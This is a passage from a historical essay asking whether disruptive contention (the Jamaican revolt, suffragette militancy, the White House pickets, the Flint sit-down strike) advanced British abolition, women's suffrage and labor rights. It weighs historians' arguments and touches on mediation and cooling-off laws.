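Starting with the slave trade may still have been sensible. The Sentience Institute, which studied the British campaign for lessons for animal advocates, concludes that strategic reforms can help end an institution under some circumstances. But some abolitionists attacked the moderate approach. In 1824 Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, published a pamphlet demanding immediate emancipation, and women's antislavery societies pressed the national leaders until they dropped "gradual" from their society's name in 1830.

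Enslaved people in Jamaica sped up abolition by rebelling. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, planned a strike for the days after Christmas 1831, when workers would refuse to return to the fields unless their owners paid them. The strike grew into an uprising of tens of thousands, who burned estates across the west of the island. The rebels killed about 14 white people. Soldiers and militia killed roughly 200 rebels, and the colonial authorities executed more than 300 afterwards. White colonists blamed the missionaries and tore down Baptist and Methodist chapels.

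The revolt affected British politics in two ways. Ministers feared another Haiti, and returning missionaries told churchgoers in Britain that slaveholders were destroying mission chapels. This gave British Baptists and Methodists a grievance of their own, much as the gag rule did for white Northerners. But the revolt was not the only cause of abolition, because the Reform Act of 1832 also gave more seats to industrial towns and fewer to the boroughs where West Indian planters bought influence.

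In 1833 well over a million people signed antislavery petitions, and Parliament voted for abolition. Slave owners received £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending. The freed people received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices", for up to six years if they were field workers. Further protest ended that system in 1838. The settlement was negotiated, but the petitions and the revolt had first given Parliament reasons to want it.

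### Anderson on why argument was not enough

In Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson draws on this history to describe morality as the rules that people can "will together". She argues that whether people can accept a rule is partly a question of fact, which nobody can answer by thinking alone. Powerful people are especially bad at answering it because they tend to mistake what suits them for what is right, and nobody can make them reconsider.

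*Moral bias and corrective practices* (Anderson, 2015) argues that this is why American abolitionists' philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, mostly failed. Slaveholders also accepted the Golden Rule and claimed to follow it, saying that enslaved people were content and better off than Northern wage workers.

Anderson's remedy is "contention", meaning that people complain about a rule, demand a change, and disrupt the rule's normal operation. This includes petitions, boycotts, escapes, breaking tools and revolts. Contention makes complaints harder for the powerful to ignore and gives them evidence they lack. Anderson compares it to a blinded drug trial, which corrects for wishful thinking but doesn't guarantee a true result. She adds that the oppressed must take part themselves.

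Escapes are her clearest example. Enslaved people kept fleeing north, and as many as 40,000 passed through Ohio alone between 1830 and 1860, according to the University of Groningen's *The Abolitionists*. Free workers did not go south and ask to become slaves. This contrast contradicted the slaveholders' claim that enslaved people were content.

Anderson also uses the example of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who opposed slavery. Condorcet thought that slavery and the denial of equal rights to women both violated people's rights. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, yet his plan for ending slavery would have kept most enslaved people in bondage for decades. He imagined that they would take revenge if freed immediately, and that their masters could meanwhile teach them to use freedom responsibly. She attributes the difference to the bias of someone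 isolated from the people he was writing about.

A third piece of evidence comes from after emancipation. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where freed people fought over the terms of their work. She argues that in each place they won more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them. Many whites had called freed people lazy for leaving plantation work to grow their own food, although those whites' ideal for themselves was to be their own boss.

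Tam accepts much of this but thinks it misdescribes Britain between 1787 and 1807. Most of the petitioners and boycotters were white. Cugoano, Olaudah Equiano and other Black abolitionists contributed importantly, but they were a small minority without an equal share in the movement. Enslaved people had also rebelled throughout history, so their resistance alone cannot explain why abolition came when it did. Tam also argues that the British public already knew slavery was wrong. The trade's defenders in Parliament talked mainly about money. A shared norm that treated the trade as part of British prosperity held people back, and the abolitionists succeeded by persuading Britons that the trade disgraced the nation.

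This is close to Douglass's view of his audience, whom he shamed with their own Declaration of Independence. The remedy could therefore work even where Anderson is wrong that people have deceived themselves, because those who know better and do nothing may need disturbing just as much. But Tam's objection is weaker for the 1833 act, because the Jamaican revolt came less than two years before it.

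Two further objections concern the thesis's scope. Anderson supports a claim about moral learning in general with evidence largely from one institution, in countries that influenced one another. Her requirement that the oppressed take part also cannot hold for everyone. Animals, infants and future generations cannot petition or strike, yet many countries have laws against animal cruelty and child labor, which other people argued and campaigned for. Anderson could reply that allies can contend for those who cannot, but this would concede that the victims' participation, though valuable, is not necessary.

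Her thesis gives little support to harsh language either, because a person who escaped at night resisted slavery without insulting anyone.

### Could slavery have ended more quietly?

Critics of the abolitionists have a serious case. The historian Lacy Ford, quoted by Providence College, concludes that the controversy over the mail convinced most white Southerners to set aside their differences and unite. By 1836, Hammond was threatening disunion and civil war. Slavery ended in the United States only after a war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers, while other countries ended it by law and paid the owners.

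If abolitionists' harsh language closed off a peaceful end to slavery, that possibility should have existed before the harsh language began. The best test is Virginia, where the legislature debated gradual emancipation in January 1832, after Nat Turner's slave revolt, and voted 73 to 58 against acting. The *Liberator* was then a year old, and the abolitionists' mailing campaign was more than three years away. The vote was close enough to suggest that some white Virginians could still have changed their minds, although it took a revolt to start the debate. Farther south, where cotton was most profitable, a peaceful end to slavery was less likely to begin with. Calhoun put the money at stake at nearly a billion dollars.

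In 1861 and 1862 Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to compensate owners in the slave states that had stayed in the Union if those states would free their slaves gradually. None accepted, not even Delaware, which had fewer than 1,800 enslaved people. Three decades of quarreling over slavery may have hardened resistance, but the war was already threatening slavery, which should have made the offer attractive.

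Negotiated emancipations elsewhere show that abolition did not always require a war, but not all of them were calm. In much of Spanish America, they followed wars of independence in which enslaved men had fought for their freedom. They also put much of the burden on the enslaved. Pennsylvania's 1780 law, for example, required children born to enslaved mothers to serve until they were 28. Even this limited law passed in a state with few slaves and no planter class strong enough to block it.

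If abolitionist agitation hardened the South, as its critics argue, and so helped to provoke secession, it also helped to bring on the war that freed four million people. In its 1860 declaration of secession, South Carolina complained that Northerners had helped slaves to escape and had stirred up others with books and pictures. Lincoln had promised not to touch slavery where it already existed, so a calmer movement might have spared the country a war but left slavery in place much longer. No abolitionist in 1835 planned to end slavery by provoking a war, and it would be reckless to recommend that as a strategy.

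Necessity has the least support of the three senses of dependence, particularly for harsh language, since Britain abolished slavery after a campaign that relied mostly on respectful petitions. The claim that conflict brought abolition sooner or carried it further is much stronger. In 1823 the British government offered milder treatment and emancipation at an unspecified date. Ten years later, after the revolt and the petitions, Parliament set a date. Other routes to abolition existed where slaveholders were few or weak, as in Pennsylvania, but there is little sign of one in the cotton South.

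The evidence is stronger for defiance than for harsh language. Escapes, revolts and persistent petitions forced opponents to respond, and those responses brought in new allies. Harsh language may have done the same by keeping slavery in the news and drawing attacks, but it occurred alongside everything else, so nobody can isolate its effect.

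## Did militancy win women the vote?

After almost forty years of petitions, the British campaign for women's votes split in the early 1900s into a polite wing and a defiant one.

Most suffragists, who campaigned lawfully, belonged to the National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies (NUWSS), formed in 1897 and led by Millicent Fawcett. They held meetings, collected signatures and lobbied members of Parliament (MPs). The NUWSS had more than 80,000 supporters by 1914, according to Holton's *Feminism and Democracy* (1980). The Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU) was smaller, and after a split in 1907 Emmeline Pankhurst and her allies ran it without elections. Bearman estimates in *An Army Without Discipline?* (2007) that it never gathered more than 300 or 400 people for a militant action.

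Both organizations asked for the vote on the same terms as men. Property rules still excluded about 40 percent of men, according to The National Archives in London, so equal terms would have given the vote mainly to women who headed households. Many Liberals expected those women to vote Conservative.

### From heckling to bombs

Militancy began with women disrupting political meetings. In February 1904 Christabel Pankhurst, Emmeline's daughter, tried to move an uninvited amendment after a speech by Winston Churchill in Manchester. She later remembered it as the hardest militant step she took, according to the historian Krista Cowman in Riddell and Cowman's *Suffrage 100* (2018). In October 1905 she and Annie Kenney, a mill worker, interrupted another meeting in the same hall to ask whether a Liberal government would give women the vote. Stewards threw them out, and both went to prison after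 a scuffle with the police. Cowman argues that these acts were militant because women did them, since men routinely heckled politicians.

Suffragettes first broke windows in June 1908. In July 1909 Marion Wallace Dunlop refused food in prison until the authorities released her, and others copied her. That August the WSPU began throwing stones and slates at halls where Liberal ministers were speaking. In Manchester, falling glass cut a man's hand badly. In Birmingham, two women on a roof threw slates that hit Prime Minister H. H. Asquith's car and injured policemen. Dora Marsden, a WSPU employee who took part in the Manchester attack, told magistrates that the women had weighed "even the cost of human life" and thought the action worthwhile.

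The government responded by force-feeding hunger strikers. Bearman finds that nearly every national newspaper approved of the decision or accepted it as a regrettable necessity. In July, some Liberal papers had argued that suffragettes deserved political prisoner status. The hunger strikes had continued since then, so the attacks on crowded meetings are the most likely reason for the change.

The arson and bombing lasted from 1912 to 1914. The historian Fern Riddell counts 52 attacks in May 1913, on targets that included churches, trains and politicians' houses. Phosphorus that suffragettes posted to MPs burned several postmen. On May 7, 1913, a bell ringer at St Paul's Cathedral heard a bomb ticking in a parcel wrapped in the WSPU's newspaper and put it in a bucket of water.

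Suffragettes continued to use earlier tactics alongside these. In 1913, as Cowman points out, they also began standing up in church to pray aloud for women in prison. A claim that "militancy" helped or hurt the cause in 1913 could therefore refer to these prayers or to bombings.

### The truce of 1910

On January 31, 1910, Emmeline Pankhurst suspended militancy. The Conciliation Committee, an all-party group of MPs under Lord Lytton with the journalist Henry Brailsford as secretary, was preparing a compromise bill. It would have given the vote to about a million women, and the committee kept it narrow so that Conservatives could support it. Bearman regards the truce as a retreat after the violence of 1909 had turned the public against the WSPU. Whatever the motive, the militants did what an AI mediator would probably have advised, and apart from one break the truce lasted almost 22 months.

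The calm had some good effects. Suffragists and suffragettes demonstrated together, and 10,000 people turned out in Newcastle. In July 1910 the bill passed its second reading, a vote on the principle, by 110 votes. The House then sent it to a committee of all its members. This effectively killed the bill, because the cabinet would not promise time for its remaining stages. Asquith, who opposed votes for women, had told his colleagues that he feared more violence and wanted to say something "mollifying" to the nonmilitants.

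In November the government again offered no time for the bill. On November 18, about 300 women marched on Parliament, and the police beat and sexually assaulted many of them. The suffragettes called it Black Friday. Brailsford gathered evidence of the brutality but complained that the march had wrecked his negotiations with Asquith. Christabel Pankhurst told his committee that this was a women's movement and that only women could conduct it.

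The truce resumed, and in May 1911 a revised bill passed its second reading by 167 votes. Asquith promised that if MPs approved such a bill again the next year, the government would give it a week of parliamentary time. That June the NUWSS supplied the largest contingent in the WSPU's procession for the coronation of George V.

David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, supported votes for women but not the Conciliation Bill. In September he warned the Liberal chief whip that it would add "hundreds of thousands of votes" to the Conservatives' strength. In November Asquith announced a different bill, which would give almost all men the vote and which MPs could amend to include women. Lloyd George had told the NUWSS beforehand through C. P. Scott, editor of the *Manchester Guardian*, and the NUWSS's leaders thought the plan improved their chances. Brailsford knew too, but he had not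 warned the WSPU. Its leaders were furious, and on November 21 the WSPU resumed breaking windows. Lloyd George then spoke publicly of "torpedoeing" the Conciliation Bill.

As a trial of de-escalation, the truce produced two large majorities, a promise and regular access to ministers, but no law. The majorities showed that most MPs who voted would accept some women voters, but gave the cabinet no reason to put this bill ahead of its own party's interests. The go-betweens also told the moderate organization about the new plan but left the militant one to learn of it from an announcement, a mistake that a mediator could have avoided.

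### Why did the 1912 bill fail?

The WSPU smashed shop windows across central London in early March 1912. On March 28, MPs rejected the third Conciliation Bill by 222 votes to 208. The NUWSS newspaper, *The Common Cause* (1912), compared the voting with the year before:

| Party | For, 1911 | Against, 1911 | For, 1912 | Against, 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 145 | 36 | 117 | 73 |
| Unionists (Conservatives) | 53 | 43 | 63 | 114 |
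| Labour | 26 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Irish Nationalists, including independents | 31 | 9 | 3 | 35 |
| Total | 255 | 88 | 208 | 222 |

The NUWSS put much of the blame on the broken windows. Its newspaper, *The Common Cause*, said that 17 Liberals and 8 Unionists who had backed the bill in 1911 voted against it to punish the militants. If eight of these 25 had still voted for the bill, it would have passed by two. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary and a supporter of the bill, told the House that the violence had done "real harm". But the NUWSS had a reason to blame its militant rival, and an MP who had changed sides to help his party could also blame the windows. *The Common Cause* itself said that some of the 25 were insincere and had wanted an excuse.

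The Irish votes are easier to explain. John Redmond's Irish Nationalists wanted parliamentary time for Home Rule, their bill for self-government in Ireland. They also expected a fight over women's votes to split the cabinet and bring down that bill, as *The Spectator* (1912) reported two days after the vote. If the 35 Irish opponents had abstained, the Conciliation Bill would have passed by 208 to 187. *The Spectator* counted 47 Irish opponents and the Press Association's *Women's Franchise* counted 41, but 35 fits the official total. The NUWSS thought the WSPU had added to the Irish members' panic by opposing Home Rule candidates at elections and harassing Churchill in Belfast. That may be true, but Home Rule alone gave them enough reason to vote against the Conciliation Bill.

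Thirteen Labour MPs who represented miners were also absent because they had gone home for a strike ballot. Their votes would still have left the bill one short, although *The Common Cause* declared that those votes would have carried it.

The larger change in the table has little to do with broken promises. Unionist votes against the bill rose from 43 to 114, although Unionist votes for it also rose. *The Common Cause* classed 96 of the 114 as settled opponents, so most had not deserted the cause. Many had not voted in 1911. Since then, Asquith had promised the bill a week of parliamentary time, which meant that passing the second reading could lead to a law, and *The Times* told MPs that they could "no longer play with this question". The window-breaking may have brought some opponents to the House, but the greater chance of the bill becoming law probably brought more.

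Holton thinks the bill might well have passed if the WSPU had kept its truce. The narrow margin makes that plausible, but the bill would still have had to pass its later stages under a government that had its own rival bill.

The WSPU called it "frivolous" to blame the window-breaking. It pointed out that the miners' strike had done far more damage, yet Parliament had just given the miners a minimum wage law. *The Common Cause* replied that the miners could wreck the nation's prosperity and the WSPU could not. This seems the better argument, because the country needed the miners' coal and they could end the damage by going back to work. Breaking windows angered people without making the government need anything from the women who did it.

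The NUWSS instead put pressure on the Liberal government through elections. In January 1912 the Labour Party resolved that any franchise reform that left out women would be unacceptable. In May the NUWSS set up an Election Fighting Fund to support Labour candidates, especially against Liberals who opposed women's suffrage. A Labour candidate could split the vote and cost the Liberals a seat. The plan was lawful and polite, but it was meant to hurt the Liberals, and several NUWSS leaders had to break with the party to carry it out.

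During the arson campaign, the Commons voted 266 to 219 against a bill to enfranchise six million women, according to *Suffrage Bill Is Rejected*. Century Ireland's *Women's Suffrage Bill Defeated* reports that only about forty MPs attended the opening debate in May 1913. The margin was worse than in 1912, but the bill also went much further, so the result does not isolate the effect of the fires.

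### What the historians dispute

June Purvis, Emmeline Pankhurst's biographer, is the leading defender of the suffragettes. In *Did militancy help or hinder the granting of women's suffrage in Britain?* (Purvis, 2019), she argues that militancy covered a broad range of legal and illegal behavior and was central to winning the vote. Her definition matches how the suffragettes used the word. It also makes her claim easier to defend, because a procession that won support counts as evidence for militancy as a whole, including arson.

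Christopher Bearman mainly disputes the WSPU leaders' claim that ordinary members escalated the violence on their own and that the leaders could not control them. He traced more than thirty demonstrations in 1909. Of the sixty or so women he could identify at those held up to mid-September, 27 were WSPU employees, and one of them, Charlotte Marsh, appeared eight times. He also argues that the stone-throwing that August was not a response to new repression, since no suffragettes were in prison when it began. This is good evidence that the leaders directed the escalation in 1909. In an earlier study, he found that they also controlled and funded the arson and bombing of 1913–14, which he calls terrorism.

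The argument became personal in 2007, when Bearman compared the suffragettes with modern Islamist terrorists. Baty (2007), in *Row erupts over suffragette tale*, quotes Purvis's reply that the suffragettes were "radical fighters in a just cause" and that Bearman relied too much on hostile newspapers. Riddell, who is more sympathetic to the suffragettes, also calls their campaign domestic terrorism and points out that they boasted in print of a "Reign of Terror." The label fits attacks that were meant to frighten the public, whether or not the attacks helped win women the vote.

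Brian Harrison argues in *A good cause force-fed by militants* (1996) that militancy delayed the vote. He says franchise reform needed the backing of a party with a majority, but Liberals would not accept votes for propertied women alone and Conservatives would not accept votes for everyone. He adds that the violence gave opponents a welcome distraction. But if the parties were as deadlocked as he says, women would probably not have won the vote before 1914 even without militancy, which weakens his claim that it delayed the vote.

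Holton credits the NUWSS and its alliance with Labour, which tied women's votes to the demand for a wider franchise for everyone. The 1918 reform took roughly that form, giving the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30. However, the alliance never faced its main test, because the war postponed the general election due by 1915, in which the NUWSS had hoped to punish the Liberals.

Other historians credit the war. In History Revealed's *How the battle for female suffrage in Britain was won*, Jad Adams notes that at least seven other countries gave women the vote in 1918, and argues that wars and revolutions made nations rethink who belonged to them. Purvis rejects the popular view that women earned the vote through war work. The age limit of 30 supports her, because it excluded many munitions workers. The war helped in more practical ways. Soldiers who had moved away from home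 had lost their right to vote, so Parliament had to rewrite the voting rules anyway, and a coalition government made it easier for the parties to share the political risk.

Riddell also says she believes that ministers in 1918 feared the militants would start again. If so, the bombings would deserve some credit for the vote, even though the WSPU had stopped its attacks when war broke out. Her claim needs evidence from ministers' papers that this fear changed their decision.

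The surviving sources cannot settle the dispute. The WSPU's archives are lost. History Today's *The Weaker Sex?* says that from 1926 the Suffragette Fellowship, a group of former militants, collected memories that reduced the campaign to a few broken windows and dwelt on the women's suffering. Newspapers of the time were often hostile, and politicians rarely admit to yielding to threats. Accounts conflict even on basic facts. Harrison says that militancy caused no fatal accidents, but Bearman cites a report that a policeman died after a crowd kicked him during a suffragette demonstration in Leeds.

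Even with better archives, the effect of militancy would be hard to isolate. The two organizations pressured the same MPs in the same years, and then the war changed the government, the electorate and the campaign at once. Historians also can't observe how the campaign would have gone without the WSPU.

### Pickets at the White House

American suffragists divided similarly, but their militants stayed nonviolent. Alice Paul had joined the WSPU as a student in England, where prison doctors force-fed her in 1909. Back home she led the National Woman's Party, whose members began silently picketing the White House on January 10, 1917. On one banner, they asked President Woodrow Wilson how long women must wait for liberty.

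The authorities left the pickets alone until the United States had entered the war. In June the women used a banner to tell visiting Russian diplomats that America was not a democracy, and onlookers tore it down. The police then began arresting the women for obstructing traffic. Judges sent about 170 of them to jail during the campaign, and Paul received a seven-month sentence. In November guards at a workhouse in Virginia beat prisoners, and doctors force-fed Paul and others who refused food. The government released the prisoners at the end of the month, and an appeals court later ruled the arrests unlawful.

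The National American Woman Suffrage Association, which had about two million members, disowned the pickets. Its president, Carrie Chapman Catt, supported the war effort, built a relationship with Wilson and ran campaigns in the states. In November 1917 her side won a referendum on women's suffrage in New York, which had more seats in the House of Representatives than any other state.

Wilson endorsed the suffrage amendment on January 9, 1918. The next day the House passed it by 274 votes to 136, exactly the two-thirds it needed. The vote came six weeks after the prisoners' release and nine weeks after the New York referendum, so its timing fits both explanations. The referendum probably changed more votes directly, because congressmen from New York now had to face women at the polls. The jailings embarrassed a president who said he was fighting for democracy, and they made Catt seem more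 reasonable to deal with. With no votes to spare, either influence could have been decisive. The Senate did not pass the amendment until June 1919.

### Which kinds of militancy helped?

No kind of militancy was necessary everywhere. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a campaign of petitions, without hunger strikes or broken windows. A stronger argument for militancy is that some kinds brought the vote sooner in countries where petitions had stalled.

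There is good evidence that heckling and going to jail at least forced the question into politics. The strongest comes from Fawcett, who had good reason to resent the militants as rivals. *Did the Suffragettes Help?* reprints a 1906 passage in which she wrote that they had done more in a year to bring the vote "within the region of practical politics" than her own side had in twelve. The WSPU's income also nearly tripled in the year to early 1909, before the worst of the stone-throwing. The White House pickets belong in the same category. They annoyed many people but injured nobody, and Congress moved toward the amendment soon after the jailings.

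Hunger strikes helped when the prisoner had done little harm, because they made the government choose between releasing her and hurting her. They worked less well for women who had thrown slates at a crowd. The case for window-breaking is weak. It kept the issue in the news, but in March 1912 it gave wavering MPs an excuse to vote against the suffrage bill, which was decided by a handful of votes.

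The evidence that militancy helped is weakest for arson and bombing. These attacks won no suffrage bill before the war, and they let ministers treat votes for women as a police matter. The main argument that they helped is Riddell's suggestion about 1918, which remains a guess. The attacks also endangered postmen, churchgoers and railway passengers, who had no power to grant women the vote.

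## What did strikes win, and what did mediators do to them?

Unlike the suffragettes, Britain's striking miners could withhold something the country needed. Strikes put so much pressure on employers and governments that the United States created permanent institutions to calm labor disputes. The labor movement therefore provides the longest record of how official mediation affects a campaign.

### How a strike exerts pressure

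A strike costs the employer sales and the workers wages. The economist Neil Chamberlain defined a union's bargaining power as the employer's cost of refusing the union's terms, relative to its cost of accepting them. Each day of a strike adds to the cost of refusing. Unlike persuasion, a strike can win concessions without changing the employer's mind. When General Motors (GM) settled with its workers in 1937, its lawyer told the union's chief negotiator, "you beat us, but I'm not going to forget it," according to American Heritage's *Shut The Goddam Plant!* (2025).

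A strike loses its pressure if the employer can carry on without the strikers. Assembly-line workers were easy to replace, and police often escorted their replacements through the picket lines. In a sit-down strike, workers stopped their machines and stayed beside them. The Michigan Supreme Court Learning Center's *Flint Sit-Down Strike* (2024) explains that this kept management from bringing in new workers. Persuasion still mattered, because governors and voters helped decide whether the police would throw the strikers out.

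### The Flint sit-down strike

GM was the world's largest manufacturer, and in 1936 it earned $284 million before tax. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 required GM to let workers organize, but the company ignored the act, expecting the Supreme Court to strike it down. American Heritage reports that from 1934 to mid-1936 GM spent $994,000 on detective agencies to find and fire union sympathizers. In June 1936 the United Automobile Workers (UAW) had 150 paid-up members in GM's factories in Flint, Michigan. By late December about 10 percent of the city's GM workers had joined, mostly in secret.

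On December 30, workers at the Fisher Body No. 1 plant learned that GM was moving out the dies, the heavy tools that stamp car bodies. They stopped work and occupied the building, and others occupied Fisher Body No. 2. Shutting down these two plants and a Cleveland plant, where workers had sat down two days earlier, could halt about three-quarters of GM's passenger-car production. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the stages of car production were so tightly linked that a few workers at choke points could stop the rest of the process.

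The strikers ran the buildings through elected committees and banned guns, liquor and sabotage, but they also made clubs. On January 11 GM cut off the heat at Fisher Body No. 2, and company guards stopped a delivery of food. After strikers forced the guards from the gate, the police attacked with tear gas. The strikers drove them back with fire hoses, bottles and steel door hinges, and the retreating police opened fire, wounding 13 people. Eleven people on the police side were also hurt. Because the strike involved some violence, Flint is not a clean example of nonviolent direct action.

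Michigan's governor, Frank Murphy, had taken office ten days earlier with labor's support. He thought the occupation violated property rights but also believed in the right to organize. He sent in the National Guard to keep order but did not tell it to clear the plants. Bunk's *Organized Labor Took a Huge Step Forward When GM Workers Sat Down* adds that Murphy had GM restore the heat and ordered the state's welfare department to provide food aid.

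### The injunctions and the settlement

GM obtained its first injunction, a court order for the strikers to leave, on January 2. The order became useless after the union revealed that the judge owned almost $220,000 of GM stock. On February 1 the union staged a fight at one Chevrolet plant to draw the guards away, then seized Chevrolet No. 4, which made all of Chevrolet's engines. The next day Judge Paul Gadola ordered the strikers out of the two Fisher plants within 24 hours and threatened a $15 million fine. The union's lawyers had argued that a company breaking the labor law should not get a court's help, but Gadola replied that one wrong does not right another.

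The strikers telegraphed Murphy that they would die before obeying. According to Time (1937), the sheriff held off at Murphy's request, and when GM obtained a writ to arrest the strikers, Murphy ordered him to ignore it. This probably prevented deaths, but it is dangerous for a governor to have the power to defy courts. George Wallace defied them to preserve segregation. Murphy's best defense is that he was delaying enforcement for a few days while the two sides talked.

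GM had refused to negotiate until the strikers left. It dropped that condition when President Franklin Roosevelt, acting through Murphy, asked both sides to meet. After the second day the two delegations rarely saw each other, so Murphy carried proposals between them. He also pressed the union, hinting that he might use the Guard to stop food from reaching the plants. GM's output had fallen from 53,000 vehicles in a peak week in December to 151 cars in the first ten days of February.

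The two sides settled on February 11. Under the agreement, reproduced in Virginia Tech's *The Settlement, February 11, 1937*, GM recognized the UAW as the bargaining agent only for the union's members. The company promised not to punish strikers and to start talks on February 16 about the union's other demands. The union agreed to leave the plants and not to strike during those talks. In a separate letter to Murphy, GM promised that for six months it would not bargain with any rival group at the struck plants over general company policy without his approval. There were 17 such plants according to American Heritage, and 20 according to Time's *Peace & Automobiles*.

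William Green, head of the rival American Federation of Labor, called the result of the GM strike a defeat for the union. Time also wrote that John L. Lewis, the union's chief negotiator, had been "badly beaten" on the terms. Yet as the strike ended, GM announced a raise of five cents an hour, which newspapers valued at $25 million a year, according to the union organizer Rose Pesotta's account, reproduced by Pitzer College. Within eight months the UAW had nearly 400,000 dues-paying members, five times as many as before. Workers had seen that they could join the union and keep their jobs, which mattered more than the wording of the agreement.

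A stronger criticism is that a minority imposed the strike on everyone else. By January 20, 88 percent of GM's workers in Flint were idle. In Virginia Tech's *General Motors Statement, January 21, 1937*, the company claimed that 110,262 employees, more than 79 percent of those at the affected plants, had protested against the strikes. The union disputed how the company had gathered the signatures. The historian Sidney Fine, quoted in American Heritage, thought a large middle group preferred working to being idle and was waiting to see who would win. The UAW later won representation elections throughout GM, so many workers had probably been frightened or undecided, although winning also attracts members. An AI mediator that surveyed the workforce in January would have reported accurately that most people wanted the strike to end, but that would not have shown whether they wanted a union.

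### What if the strikers had left first?

Asking strikers to leave a plant before negotiations begin means asking them to give up their leverage before the company has given up anything, even if the request sounds neutral. Murphy came close to arranging such an evacuation on January 15. The union agreed to evacuate the plants, and GM agreed not to resume production while the two sides bargained. The Press' *Truce in Motor Strike* (1937) reported that state observers would make sure nobody removed machinery or brought in strikebreakers.

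Before the strikers left the Flint plants, the union learned that GM had also invited the Flint Alliance to the talks. The Alliance was a new group, led by a former mayor, that opposed the strike and claimed to speak for most of the city's idle workers. The union called off the evacuation. If the strikers had already left, the union would have had to either negotiate alongside a group friendly to the company or try to retake guarded buildings. The UAW would probably have won much less, or won it later.

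But strikers who leave a plant before a settlement do not always lose. In March 1937 thousands of workers occupied Chrysler's plants in Detroit. Murphy persuaded them to leave in exchange for the company's promise not to operate during negotiations, and he stationed state troops there to enforce it. Chrysler settled within two weeks. The union was stronger at Chrysler than it had been at GM, and Chrysler's managers had seen what happened in Flint. Even so, the case suggests that the strikers could safely leave as long as someone they trusted kept the machines idle. An AI mediator that measured success by whether the strikers had left would overlook this condition unless it also tracked whether production had restarted.

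### Industrial peace through bargaining power

The law that GM had ignored, the National Labor Relations Act, was meant to reduce conflict by giving workers more bargaining power. In it, the U.S. Congress (1935) blamed strikes on employers who denied workers the right to organize and refused to bargain. Congress also found that unequal bargaining power held down wages, which reduced purchasing power and worsened depressions. The Act gave workers a legal right to form unions, bargain collectively and act together. Employers could no longer fire them for union membership or refuse to bargain with representatives chosen by a majority. Section 13 protected the right to strike.

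The logic is that an employer who expects an effective strike has a reason to bargain before one starts. Congress also separated enforcement from mediation by barring the new National Labor Relations Board from hiring its own mediators where the Department of Labor could supply them. The officials who decided whether an employer had broken the law therefore did not also have to persuade that employer to settle. But the act excluded farm and domestic workers, who made up much of the Black workforce in the South.

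Strikes at first increased under the act, more than doubling in the United States from 2,172 in 1936 to 4,740 in 1937. The Supreme Court upheld the act in April 1937, during a wave of sit-downs, and scholars still dispute whether the strikes influenced the justices. After the ruling, unions had a lawful way to win recognition, and the public lost patience with sit-downs. In 1939 the Court held that employers could fire sit-down strikers even if the employers had broken labor law first. In *The Depression Era Sit-Down Strikes and the Limits of Liberal Labor Law*, White (2010) argues that the sit-downs were essential to meaningful labor rights but also set off a legal attack that spread to other militant tactics.

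### Did violence and disruption pay?

The labor historians Philip Taft and Philip Ross reviewed a century of American strikes in *American Labor Violence* (1969), written for a presidential commission on violence. They identified more than 700 deaths and concluded that the United States had the bloodiest labor history of any industrial nation. The most common cause of violence was an employer's refusal to recognize a union. They found that violence almost always hurt the union, because it lost strikers public sympathy and brought in troops, whose arrival usually helped the employer. They credited the National Labor Relations Board with much of the later decline in violence. This is good evidence for Congress's theory, but only in the sense that fewer people were killed, since the country still had nearly 5,000 strikes in 1946.

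Taft and Ross wrote a narrative history and did not compare matched strikes. Violence often began when an employer brought in replacements, so strikes that were already failing may have been more likely to turn violent. David Snyder and William Kelly found that violent strikes in Italy between 1878 and 1903 succeeded less often than peaceful ones, but Edward Shorter and Charles Tilly found the opposite tendency in France.

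The sociologist William Gamson took a broader sample in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He studied 53 American groups that had challenged established interests between 1800 and 1945, including many unions, and asked two questions about each. Did its opponents come to accept it as a legitimate representative? And did the people it spoke for gain new advantages? Twenty groups achieved both, and 22 achieved neither. Gamson's results for new advantages varied with the group's experience of violence:

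| Experience of violence | Groups | Share that won new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Used violence | 8 | 75% |
| Neither used nor suffered it | 38 | 53% |
| Suffered it without fighting back | 7 | 0% |

The first row rests on only eight groups, six of which won. Gamson thought these groups turned to violence when they were already confident, and that it was secondary to tactics such as strikes, so he did not conclude that violence causes success. The last row may likewise show that authorities attack groups that are already weak. Jack Goldstone reanalyzed the data in 1980 and found that groups which did not try to replace their opponents usually won eventually, whatever their tactics. Their victories clustered in national crises. If he is right, the Depression and Roosevelt's 1936 landslide contributed a good deal to the strikers' victory at Flint.

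Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argue in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that poor people gain most by withdrawing the cooperation that institutions need, particularly when politicians fear losing voters. They compared American movements of the unemployed, industrial workers, Black Southerners and welfare recipients. In their view, industrial workers made their main gains through mass strikes, and union leaders then helped contain the disruption. The Flint agreement fits this account because it required the union to exhaust negotiation before striking again.

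However, Piven and Cloward chose movements that had produced great upheavals, so their cases cannot show how often disruption fails. Gamson and Emilie Schmeidler objected in 1984 that organization can also make disruption possible. The Flint strike supports their point, because organizers planned the capture of Chevrolet No. 4 and ran a kitchen that fed the strikers for six weeks. The union also kept the gains after the occupation ended.

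### Cooling-off periods

Congress also tried to calm labor conflict by delaying strikes. Under the Railway Labor Act of 1926, which Congress extended to airlines in 1936, neither side may strike, lock workers out or change the disputed terms while negotiation and mediation continue. A federal board decides when mediation has failed. If either side then refuses arbitration, a 30-day cooling-off period begins. The president can appoint an emergency board, which has 30 days to recommend terms, and both sides must then wait another 30 days. The journalist Becky Little explains that the law delays strikes because rail and air strikes disrupt interstate commerce.

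The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, passed after the great postwar strike wave, banned several union tactics, including secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one company to stop dealing with another. It also set up a procedure for strikes that might "imperil the national health and safety", which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The UPS-Teamsters Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley’s National Emergency Provisions*. A board reports to the president, who can have the attorney general ask a court to stop the strike or lockout for 80 days. If the two sides haven't agreed after 60 days, workers vote on the employer's final offer. They may strike once the 80 days are over.

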